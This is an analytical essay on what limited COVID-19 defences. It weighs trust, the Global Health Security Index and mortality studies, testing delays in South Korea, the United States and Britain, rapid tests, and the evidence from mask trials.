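The bottleneck was technical, because no minister could have known the answer in January, but finding it took organisation. Britain's National Health Service let one trial recruit patients in 176 hospital organisations. The researchers kept the paperwork short so that busy doctors could take part, and the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients instead of trying unproven drugs outside trials. Doctors in many other countries had the same drug and plenty of patients, but they ran trials too small to detect a benefit of this size.

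### The institutional reply

People who think institutions were the constraint also argue that a vaccine saves nobody until someone has made it, shipped it and persuaded people to take it. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income ones. Poor countries have younger populations, which explains part of the difference, but they also received far fewer doses.

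In the same model, vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths, and vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021, as WHO had hoped, would have averted only about 600,000 more. Those who see technology as the constraint can argue from these figures, but they compare everything vaccines achieved with one improvement in how governments shared them. Averting the 19.8 million deaths already depended on the factories, health services and public campaigns that got people vaccinated. CEPI itself acknowledges that its 100-day goal will require better organisation, governance and financing.

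Hong Kong's experience also supports the institutional explanation. According to *Real-world COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against the Omicron BA.2 variant*, any adult there could get a free vaccine from 26 February 2021, more than ten months before the deadly wave. *Lessons learned from the fifth wave of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* calls the deaths of unvaccinated old people "an expected tragedy". Mefsin and colleagues link older residents' reluctance to low confidence in the government and, among those who were already ill, to fear of side effects. Once the wave began, the city pushed to vaccinate old people, and by 21 March 2022 two-dose coverage among those aged 80 and over had risen from 18% to 39% with the same vaccines as before.

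## What predicted national death rates

Low confidence in the government was one reason so many of Hong Kong's oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived. According to the third view of the pandemic, such differences between societies mattered more than technical capacity or formal preparedness. People who trust their government and each other follow advice more quickly. A young population loses fewer people to a virus that mostly kills the old, and an island can close its borders.

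Researchers have tested this view by comparing countries' infection and death rates with characteristics such as trust, age, wealth and preparedness. Such comparisons can explain why some countries did worse than others, but they cannot detect a constraint that every country shared. No country had a vaccine in spring 2020, so the lack of one cannot explain why Peru lost more people than Norway, even if it caused more deaths in both countries than anything else did. The comparisons therefore help to weigh institutions against trust, age and geography, but are little help in judging how much technology mattered.

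### Trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, writing as the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, *The Lancet*, 2022) is the best-known attempt to identify what predicted national death rates. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It analyses the share of people infected and the infection fatality rate, which multiply to give a country's death rate. Separating the two is useful because behaviour mostly affects how many people catch the virus, while age mostly affects how many of those infected die.

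Some of the variation came from conditions largely unrelated to the pandemic response. Down To Earth's *Greater trust in government, people could have reduced COVID-19 caseload, fatality rate* lists income per head, age, average body mass index, altitude and seasonality. After adjusting for such conditions, the researchers found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, where they trusted one another, and where there was less corruption. IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022) lists factors that had no significant relationship with infection or fatality rates, including preparedness scores, hospital capacity, universal health care, democracy and income inequality.

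The relationship with trust was modest. An article on the website of Edelman, a public relations firm, reports that trust in government accounted for 7% of the differences in adjusted infection rates, and that trust between people was a stronger predictor. Trust did not explain differences in how deadly the virus was, according to the Malaysian news site CodeBlue, so any effect on deaths must have come from preventing infections. Down To Earth cites an estimate that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections with more trust. If the same share of infected people had died, deaths would also have been 12.9% lower. That would have saved many lives, but most of the deaths would still have occurred.

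Even these figures are valid only if trust caused the lower infection rates, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Governments that people trust have often earned it by running honest services and keeping promises. If so, the finding partly supports the view that institutions limited pandemic defense, because good institutions help produce trust. Surveys also measure trust imperfectly. The study drew partly on Gallup polls, and people in repressive countries may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

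Some findings may also be due to chance. An account of the research published by the World Economic Forum (2022) mentions more than two dozen factors. If 24 unrelated factors each have a 5% chance of appearing significant, about one will do so by luck. Luck is less likely here because both kinds of trust and low corruption pointed the same way. A more serious problem is that most infections went undetected, so the infection rates were largely estimates.

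A country can have one kind of trust without the other. CodeBlue reports that Malaysia had high trust in government and high vaccine coverage, but low trust between people and somewhat high corruption. The researchers advised investing more in risk communication and community engagement to increase confidence in public health guidance. They evidently think governments can build trust before the next pandemic, even if they can't do so during one.

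### The preparedness index and its apparent failure

The most surprising null result concerned preparedness scores. The best known are from the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which gives each of 195 countries a score out of 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, published the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan.

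The first edition asked 140 questions in six categories. Four categories cover a country's ability to prevent outbreaks, detect them, respond quickly and treat the sick. A fifth covers compliance with international norms. The sixth, the risk environment, covers conditions that make a country more vulnerable, such as ineffective government, poverty and weak infrastructure. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* quotes the Index's aim of prioritizing "functional, tested, proven capabilities". But the assessors relied on publicly available information, so they could miss unpublished strengths and give credit for plans that existed only on paper.

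The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2. Within months, the top two countries had some of the highest reported death rates in the world.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' Global Health Security index scores with their reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The correlation was similar, 0.37, for the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), an assessment that WHO runs with each country's cooperation and that 96 countries had completed. Preparedness scores also did little to predict when a country would find its first case. The volume of air travel from China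 predicted this far better.

When Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, the Index no longer predicted death rates, but age did. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate (95% interval 1% to 21%). These increases compound, so a country with 20 points more would have about 6.7 times the death rate (1.1²⁰). Rich countries have both older populations and higher preparedness scores, so age could make preparation look harmful.

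Most other studies also found that the Index failed to predict lower mortality. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 12 studies of the Index and mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer, and three found no significant relationship. (The total is 13 because one study found opposite results at different dates.) This count gives too much weight to the early studies, several of which used deaths reported in the first months of the pandemic, when the virus had hit some countries hard and barely reached others.

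### What changed when researchers corrected the data

Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), the study that Prasiska and colleagues counted twice, compared index scores with reported death rates in 20 European countries with broadly similar age structures and reasonably good data. The correlation depended heavily on the date. It was +0.52 in mid-2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, and was −0.55 in July 2021. By the end of 2021 it was −0.71, so the better-prepared countries clearly tended to have lower reported death rates.

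The reversal happened because the pandemic moved east. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had escaped the first wave and had four of the five lowest death rates in July 2020, which made them look better protected than they were. A year later, they had four of the five highest. Bulgaria also had the lowest preparedness score of the 20 countries.

Elsewhere in the world, undercounting was a bigger problem. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 with IHME's estimates of the actual totals. High-income countries had reported 74.6% of their estimated deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa only 8.8%. If the true death rate had been the same in both, the reported rate would still have been more than eight times as high in the high-income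 countries. Countries with higher preparedness scores also reported a larger share of their deaths, even after adjustment for national income.

They then tested the Index on three measures of deaths before vaccines were widely available. The table gives the ratio of death rates associated with a 10% higher score (for example, 55 instead of 50), with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no relationship, and a ratio below 1 means lower death rates in countries with higher scores.

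| Measure of deaths | 100 days after first case | 300 days after first case |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 (0.93–1.14) | 1.09 (0.98–1.22) |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.93 (0.83–1.04) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) | 0.90 (0.81–1.00) |

(The paper's discussion of the results gives 1.03 and 0.93 as the figures for 300 days, but its own table lists them under day 100.)

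At 300 days, correcting for missing deaths removed the apparent harm from preparedness, and adjusting for age then showed a benefit. That benefit is uncertain because the final interval reaches 1.00. The JEE had a somewhat stronger relationship with deaths (ratio 0.85), and its score for detecting outbreaks had the strongest, at 0.73 (0.63–0.86). The relationship with the GHS Index was stronger at 100 days than at 300. That makes sense if prepared countries can mobilise quickly at first, while later results depend more on what governments decide and what the public will tolerate.

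### The choice of death estimates

Both corrections depend on the true number of deaths, which is unknown for much of the world. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters. It covered excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, Ledesma and colleagues divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if its people had died of COVID-19 at the US rates for their ages.

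Suppose the American rate was 0.05% for people under 65 and 1.5% for older people. Two countries each have 10 million people and 24,500 excess deaths. In one, 5% of people are 65 or over, so the expected number of deaths is 12,250 and the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2.0. In the other, 20% are, so the expected number is 34,000 and the ratio is 0.72. Both countries had the same number of excess deaths per person, but after adjusting for age, the younger country's death rate was nearly three times as high.

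This adjustment changed the correlation between preparedness and excess deaths from +0.11, which is too weak to distinguish from zero, to −0.39. After a further adjustment for income, each additional 5 points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37), compared with a world average of 1.79.

These figures use IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When the researchers repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's, so the three sets of estimates differ most for the countries with the greatest influence on the result.

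The 2023 paper defends the IHME figures by arguing that the other two models seem to rely more on officially reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. In Zambia, researchers who tested bodies found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures showed. But IHME's totals are outliers compared with those of other models, and almost all of its figures for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical predictions. If the variables behind those predictions reflect the quality of a country's health system, the model will assign more deaths to poorly prepared countries whether or not more people died there, which would build part of the paper's result into the data.

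Four of the paper's eight authors had ties to the Index, which is another reason for caution. Three worked at NTI, which co-produces it, and the fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to write its reports. The paper lists no competing interests, but it does report the WHO and *Economist* results that undercut its conclusion. It used the 2021 edition of the Index, which the assessors compiled during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. After age adjustment, none of the three sets of estimates supports the early claim that well-prepared countries did worse, though it is less certain that they did better.

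Countries with a better risk environment, one category of the Index, had lower age-adjusted mortality in all three sets of estimates. Within that category, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with mortality in the IHME estimates, much stronger than the correlation for the whole Index.

Public confidence in government was still associated with lower mortality after adjustment for income, but trust in medical and health advice was not. This is compatible with Bollyky and colleagues' finding that trust mattered for infections, but it suggests that the effect of trust depends on whom people trust and how researchers ask about it.

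### Islands

Islands weaken the overall relationship between preparedness and deaths. Many small Pacific island states have very low preparedness scores because they have few laboratories and hospitals, yet they lost few people to COVID-19. Average age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was 59 per 100,000 across 49 islands and island states, compared with 155 across other countries.

Preparedness predicts mortality much better among non-islands than among islands. Across 145 non-island countries and territories, the correlation between the preparedness score and age-adjusted excess mortality is −0.53. After adjusting for income, a score 5 points higher is associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Across islands, the correlation is −0.17, which could easily be chance. These mortality figures come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME leads, so they share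 the weakness of the 2023 study and do not independently confirm its findings.

This is probably because an island that keeps the virus out has less need of the capacities the Index measures. But being an island helps only if the government is willing to close the border, and the comparison counts Britain as an island even though it left its borders open in March 2020. It also counts South Korea as part of a continent, even though the country functions much like an island.

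The Index may have rewarded the wrong policy. It gives more points to countries that have not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease, in line with WHO's long-standing advice against unnecessary restrictions. Among non-island countries, those with more of these points had higher excess mortality. This suggests that the scoring reflected assumptions that COVID-19 put in doubt, though it does not prove that border closures saved lives, since the countries differed in other ways.

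### Preparedness or wealth

A country's preparedness score might simply indicate how rich and well run it is. In Goldschmidt's European figures for July 2021, the correlation with excess mortality was −0.69 for the Index and −0.71 for national income per head, so the Index predicted deaths no better than income did.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested the idea using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not rely on modelled deaths. They measured excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, which partly allows for age because expected deaths are higher in countries with older populations.

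Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. This is the best evidence that the relationship isn't just a product of IHME's model. But within the advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 and emerging ones 47.4. If the advanced economies also did better for other reasons, such as richer households or more stable governments, the combined data would show a relationship between preparedness and survival even if preparedness made no difference within either group.

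Jang and colleagues conclude that the Index is better read as a marker of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. That is plausible, but splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, with a narrower range of scores, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit. The 2024 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues suggests such a benefit. The age-adjusted death ratios were 0.90 in low-income countries, 0.78 in lower-middle-income countries, 0.91 in upper-middle-income countries and 0.87 in high-income countries. None is statistically significant by itself, but all four are below 1. These ratios again depend on IHME's estimates. The sample of 59 has the opposite weakness, since countries with complete records are mostly richer, and the question matters most in poorer countries.

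Jang and colleagues also found that only two categories of the Index, early detection and the risk environment, were significantly related to excess mortality in 2021. Health-system capacity had a weaker relationship with it than they expected. Their model predicted excess mortality of 11.6% for advanced economies and 28.3% for emerging ones, and the risk environment contributed more to that difference than any other category.

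After subtracting officially reported COVID-19 deaths, the researchers found almost no excess deaths in advanced economies, but about 10% more deaths than expected in emerging economies in 2020 and 2021. They attribute this excess to disrupted health care and other strains. Much of it could instead be undiagnosed COVID-19, given how many deaths poorer countries missed. Both explanations point to weak institutions or a lack of money, but only undiagnosed COVID-19 would mean that inadequate testing was part of the problem.

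### The United States

The United States remains an exception after all these corrections. It had the highest preparedness score in the world, but only the 41st-lowest age-adjusted excess mortality among 57 high-income countries in a 2023 paper by Ledesma and colleagues. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four lowest.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 15% for −0.39. Even if every estimate in the 2023 paper is right, the other 85% comes from something else, including errors in the data. Exceptions are therefore to be expected, and a country's score is a poor guide to how that country will do, although preparation may still help on average.

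The United States ranked first on the Index overall, but only 30th among the 57 high-income countries on risk environment, the part of the Index that best predicted deaths. Its risk environment rank was much closer to its rank for mortality. Its laboratories, plans and emergency stockpiles could raise its total score, but they did not make up for political and social weaknesses. An index that adds its categories together fits this result less well than a model in which the weakest factor limits a country's defense.

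Critics say the Index leaves out political leadership. Prasiska and colleagues cite the conflicting guidance from President Trump and public health experts as an example. The criticism is partly right, because the Index does not measure what a particular president or minister will do when a new virus appears. Goldschmidt thinks any forward-looking score would have to forecast this, and doubts that anyone can. But the Index does assess how effective a government usually is, and the 2021 edition includes public confidence in government, so it covers some of what the Independent Panel thought such scores had left out.

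National leadership does not explain all the variation in death rates either. Goldschmidt reports that the highest age-adjusted COVID-19 death rate among American states was 5.4 times the lowest. The states had the same president and the same national score, but they had different governors and rules, and their residents differed in wealth, health and trust. The partisan gap in vaccination later became one of the most visible differences.

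The 2023 paper blames a fragmented response, in which states adopted different measures and officials sent mixed messages. It also cites early institutional rules that kept the country from quickly using its diagnostic equipment. A preparedness score can reflect a country's good laboratories, but those laboratories can't detect an outbreak until officials let them test for it.

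## Why testing was late in some countries

By late January 2020, scientists in the United States, South Korea and Britain all knew how to test for the virus. A month later, South Korea was running more than 10,000 tests a day, Britain about 1,000, and the United States a few hundred at most. Comparing these countries is a good test of the institutional view because the science was nearly the same in all three.

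### How a PCR test works

The standard test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to detect. A technician extracts genetic material from a nose or throat swab. The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme copies them into DNA. The technician adds primers, short pieces of synthetic DNA that stick to either end of one stretch of the viral genome. A machine heats the mixture to separate the DNA strands, then cools it so the primers attach and a second enzyme copies the stretch between them. Each round roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 rounds turn one copy into about a billion (2³⁰). A fluorescent probe lights up as the copies accumulate. If the sample contains no virus, the primers have nothing to attach to and the mixture stays dark.

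Designing such a test mostly means choosing a stretch of genome that the new virus has and its relatives lack. Anyone with the sequence can do this on a computer and order the primers from a company, which can make them within days. Christian Drosten's team at the Charité hospital in Berlin began before the genome came out, using the sequences of related viruses. WHO published the team's protocol on 13 January. The team had no sample of the new virus, so it checked the test partly on RNA from the SARS virus of 2003.

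### South Korea and the United States

During the MERS outbreak of 2015, South Korean hospitals had no approved commercial test. The country then changed its law so that regulators could approve unlicensed kits quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, health officials met more than 20 companies, asked them to make tests and promised swift approval. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February about 50 laboratories and hospitals were using it, and the country could run about 3,000 tests a day. Regulators approved a second kit on 12 February. When officials discovered an outbreak at a church in Daegu on 18 February, they already had kits to test the congregation.

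Approving a kit in about a week meant accepting limited evidence. South Korean authorities reduced the risk by comparing the companies' results with those of the government's own test, and they kept checking the kits after approval.

The United States also authorised its first test on 4 February, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had designed that test and made the kits itself. Within days of receiving the kits, many state laboratories found that they gave a positive signal even with purified water.

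The kit tested for three stretches of the viral genome, called N1, N2 and N3. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel* (2021), CDC scientists traced the fault to two errors. Synthetic viral material from the CDC's own laboratory had contaminated the N1 component. The N3 component had a design flaw that let its primers and probe react with one another when no virus was present. In 2023 the health department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls for the failure. NPR, the American public broadcaster, had reported in 2020 on an internal CDC review, which found that the laboratory shipped the kit even though a late quality check suggested it could fail about a third of the time.

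Most state laboratories could only wait for a replacement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, normally let hospital and university laboratories use tests they had designed themselves. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA required them to apply for authorisation first. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed his application in February and learned that he also had to send it by post. On 24 February the association that represents public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests.

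The CDC also restricted who could be tested. On 19 February, doctors in California suspected that a severely ill woman had COVID-19, but she did not fit the CDC's criteria because she had not travelled to China or met a known patient. They got her result a week later.

On 26 February the CDC told laboratories they could leave out N3 and use the rest of the kit. On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests before it reviewed them. By 6 March, reporters at *The Atlantic* could confirm fewer than 2,000 people tested in the United States. South Korea had tested more than 150,000, roughly 500 times as many per capita.

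### Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's seventh report (2026) covers testing, contact tracing and isolation. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the inquiry found that scientists had an effective test by mid-January, but that Britain had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months.

Public Health England, the agency then responsible, relied at first on its own laboratories, 12 of which could run the test by mid-February. Contact tracing was even more limited. On 18 February the government's scientific advisers heard that the agency could handle five new cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts, and might manage 50 cases. On 12 March the government stopped testing and tracing in the community and reserved most tests for hospital patients.

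Hallett, the inquiry's chair, attributes that decision to an apparently technical bottleneck, a shortage of tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. But LBC also reports her finding that officials did not know what public and private laboratories could already do, and failed to work with them or with local authorities experienced in contact tracing. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* describes the problem as a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Germany, which coordinated a wide network of public and private laboratories, was running about 50,000 tests a day by late March, when Britain managed about 9,000.

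On 2 April the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The government opened large new laboratories with universities and companies, and on 1 May Hancock announced 122,347 tests for the previous day. About 40,000 of these were kits that had been posted but not necessarily used. Even without them, testing had grown about ninefold in a month, so much of the earlier shortage must have been avoidable.

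The table gives approximate tests per day, with tests per million people in brackets.

| | United States | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2020 | a few hundred at most (under 1) | over 10,000 (about 200) | 1,000 (15) |
| End of March | 100,000 (300) | 9,000 (170) | 9,000 (130) |
| End of April, excluding posted kits | 220,000 (670) | 6,000 (120) | 80,000 (1,200) |

### Which delays were technical

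South Korea's timetable gives a rough way to divide the American delay. South Korea approved its first private test kit on 4 February, 25 days after the genome was published. Some of that time was unavoidable because companies had to make and check the kits. Another 25 days passed before the FDA let other laboratories in the United States use their own tests. This second delay was mainly due to governance, since South Korea had already approved a private test. It mattered because an epidemic that doubles every three days grows more than 300-fold in 25 days.

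The CDC's faulty components were a technical failure of a kind common in new products. The failure mattered so much because the United States had made itself dependent on a single supplier. If South Korea's first kit had failed, laboratories there could have switched to a second kit eight days later. The United States had no comparable backup and no contracts for the big commercial laboratories to add capacity in an emergency. The country could also have used the Berlin test design, which was public.

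Once many laboratories could test, shortages of materials became the limit. Laboratories ran out of the chemicals that extract RNA. One of the main makers of swabs was in Lombardy, the centre of Italy's outbreak, and in March the American military flew swabs out of northern Italy. By late March one company, Quest Diagnostics, had a backlog of about 160,000 samples. Regulators could not have ended these shortages at once by changing a rule. Governments could have stockpiled swabs and chemicals before 2020, but judged by what was possible after the genome came out, much of this part of the delay was technical. Scientists eased the shortages by finding alternatives, such as testing saliva or skipping the extraction step.

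The FDA had reason to be cautious. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without first reviewing them. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency tightened the rules again. South Korea's approach of checking tests after approving them was probably better than either waiting for full evidence or requiring almost none.

### Rapid tests and what a test is for

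Rapid antigen tests, also called lateral flow tests, detect a protein of the virus instead of its genes. A few drops of liquid carry the sample along a paper strip. If the protein is present, antibodies fixed to the strip catch it and a coloured line appears within about half an hour. Pregnancy tests had used the same principle for decades. The strip does not multiply the protein, so it misses infections with little virus. In a large trial of rapid testing in Liverpool in November 2020, it detected only 40% of the infections that PCR found in people without symptoms, but about 90% of those with the most virus.

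Whether 40% is a bad result depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the patient has the virus at all, while someone deciding whether to visit a grandparent needs to know whether they are contagious today. People are usually most contagious when they carry the most virus, and PCR tests can stay positive for weeks afterwards. The epidemiologist Michael Mina, then at Harvard, argued from mid-2020 that regulators should judge cheap rapid tests by how well they found contagious people.

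Speed can make up for much lost accuracy. Suppose infected people are contagious for six days, take a test on the first, and stay home only after a positive result. A PCR test that catches 95% of infections but takes three days to return a result prevents 0.95 × 3/6, or about 48%, of the contagious days they would otherwise spend around others. A rapid test that catches 70% and gives an immediate result prevents 70%.

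The FDA mostly treated rapid tests as medical diagnostics and compared them with PCR. In December 2020 it authorised the first one that Americans could use at home without a prescription, but such tests remained scarce and expensive through much of 2021. England offered everyone two free rapid tests a week from April 2021. In June 2021 the FDA told Americans to throw away their Innova tests, citing doubts about their accuracy, while Britain was still handing out millions of them. The British regulator reviewed the FDA's concerns and extended its approval.

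The British choice had risks too. Critics such as Jon Deeks, a biostatistician at Birmingham University, warned that a false negative might encourage a contagious person to go out. But researchers who compared Liverpool with similar areas estimated that offering rapid tests to everyone in the city reduced hospital admissions by about a quarter over two months. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the tests from that of the restrictions and publicity that came with them.

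### Whether faster testing alone would have saved lives

Testing cuts transmission only if infected people get tested, hear the result while still contagious, and then stay away from others. Suppose half of infected people get tested, 80% of those hear in time, and 60% of those stay home. Testing then isolates 24% of infected people (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6). Giving everyone who is tested their result in time raises this to 30%, while persuading 90% of those who hear in time to stay home raises it to 36%.

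Contact tracing can still fail if diagnosis is slow. Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled this in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (2020), assuming that distancing had already cut the average number of people each case infected to 1.2. If diagnosis came three days or more after first symptoms, even perfect tracing could not bring that number below one, as needed for the epidemic to shrink.

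In late September 2020, a spreadsheet in England ran out of rows, and 15,841 positive results reached contact tracers late, although the infected people received their results as usual. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), compared areas with more late cases to areas with fewer. They estimated that the delay led to about 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. That is about eight infections for each late case, which seems high, and the estimate is only valid if the two groups of areas would otherwise have had similar epidemics. Even if the true effect was much smaller, tracing prevented deaths that testing alone would not have.

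Isolation was probably the weakest part of the British system. Louise Smith and colleagues (2021) analysed 37 national surveys in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*. Only 18% of people with the main symptoms said they had requested a test, and 43% said they had isolated fully. People in financial hardship were less likely to isolate. But in official surveys in 2021, more than eight in ten people with a confirmed infection said they had followed the isolation rules, so a positive test does seem to change behaviour. According to Hits Radio, the inquiry found that people asked to isolate got too little financial and practical support.

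Testing only people who felt ill also missed many who were spreading the virus. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), witnesses told the inquiry that officials did not take transmission by people without symptoms seriously enough.

Britain eventually built an enormous system, with a total budget of £37 billion. Hallett calls it "extremely effective" once established, but in March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the programme's effect on infections justified its cost. They may be judging different things, since the system delivered tests on a huge scale but Britain still had its deadliest wave that winter. Local public health directors say that poor access to real-time data made it very hard to monitor whether measures were working, and they want detailed local data, down to the postcode (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds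 to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*).

By the end of 2020, South Korea had carried out only about a tenth as many tests per person as Britain or the United States, and had far fewer deaths. It needed fewer tests because it had started early and combined testing with tracing and supervised isolation, which kept cases low. Testing as early as South Korea did would probably have saved many lives in Britain, but only if the government could also have traced and isolated people. Hallett notes that Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had much lower death rates in the first six months. Those countries also differed from Britain in other ways, including their border policies, so the comparison cannot show how much testing contributed to their lower death rates.

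## Masks, airborne spread and public advice

Advice to the public costs less than testing, and officials can change it in a day without building a laboratory. So when bad advice lasts for months, either nobody knows better or an institution has failed to use what people know. In 2020, American and international health agencies first advised healthy people not to wear masks, and WHO denied that the virus was airborne. The agencies later reversed both positions.

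### Advice against masks

Hong Kong called for masks in public on 24 January 2020 and mainland China a week later, according to NPR's *Why There Are So Many Different Guidelines For Face Masks* (2020). American officials advised the public against them. On 29 February Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" According to KFF Health News, he warned that masks would not help the public and that buying them would leave health workers without enough. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told CBS News there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". He thought masks might block some droplets but protected people less than they imagined, and that wearers would touch their faces more often.

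Mask shortages were a large part of the reason for the early advice against public mask-wearing. A WHO spokeswoman told NPR that WHO still advised the general public against masks because it was concerned about supplies for medical workers. An epidemiologist at the EU's disease-control agency gave a similar reason, but on its public website the agency said only that masks did not protect the wearer. In June, Fauci also attributed the early advice to the shortage, according to Business Insider.

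The officials probably doubted that masks worked and weren't just hiding a shortage. Earlier trials gave them reason to doubt it. In American university residences, for example, masks had made no difference to laboratory-confirmed influenza. But telling people that masks were useless was less accurate than saying that masks might help a little and that nurses needed them more.

Evidence that people could spread the virus before they felt ill strengthened the case for masks, which can protect the wearer and also trap droplets from a wearer who is infected. If people who feel well can spread the virus, asking only those with coughs to stay at home or wear a mask is not enough, and everyone needs one. Studies had pointed to such spread since at least February, and the CDC cited them on 3 April when it recommended homemade cloth masks, which did not compete with hospital supplies. Live Science's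 *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* reports that Adams admitted the guidance "has been confusing to the American people". At the same news conference, President Trump said he would not wear a mask.

WHO changed its advice on 5 June 2020. *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* told governments to encourage mask-wearing where the virus was spreading and people could not keep apart. WHO acknowledged that "high quality or direct scientific evidence" for masking healthy people was still missing. It acted without a decisive trial, relying on studies of spread by people without symptoms, observational evidence from several countries and the difficulty of distancing.

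### What the trials found

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial, which covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. The researchers paired similar villages and randomly chose one of each pair for a campaign of free masks, reminders in markets and mosques, and encouragement from local leaders. Over eight weeks, 42.3% of people observed in the campaign villages wore masks properly, compared with 13.3% in the others.

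The main outcome was the share of people who reported symptoms and had antibodies to the virus, which was 0.68% in the mask villages and 0.76% in the others. After statistical adjustment, that was a reduction of about 9%, with a confidence interval from zero to 18%. Villages given surgical masks had an 11% reduction. The result for cloth masks, the kind the CDC had recommended, was too uncertain to distinguish a similar benefit from none.

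WHO had worried that masks would make people careless. In Bangladesh, 29.2% of people in the mask villages kept their distance from others, compared with 24.1% in the other villages. This weakens WHO's objection, but it also means distancing may account for some of the reduction in infections.

*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022) points out that the trial's two groups differed by only 20 cases, with 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others. The rates differed more because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and 156,938 in the others. The staff who asked for consent knew which villages were getting masks, and they recorded more households as absent in the villages where they had no masks to offer.

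At the comparison villages' rate, the 13,559 extra people in the mask villages would have added about 96 cases. Enrolment bias could explain nearly the whole effect only if they added almost none, and the critics concede that such a large difference may be unlikely. Their other objection is harder to answer. The trial tested blood only from people who reported symptoms, and the samples were positive equally often in both groups, so the difference in cases arose because fewer people in the mask villages reported symptoms. Masks may have prevented all kinds of respiratory infection equally, or people who had accepted a free mask may have been less inclined to report a cough.

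In January 2023 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. It pooled the Bangladesh trial with others, most of them from before COVID-19, and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to the risk of flu-like or COVID-like illness. The risk with masks was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% interval 0.84 to 1.09). Tom Jefferson, the lead author, told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Two months later Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called "masks don't work" an inaccurate reading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

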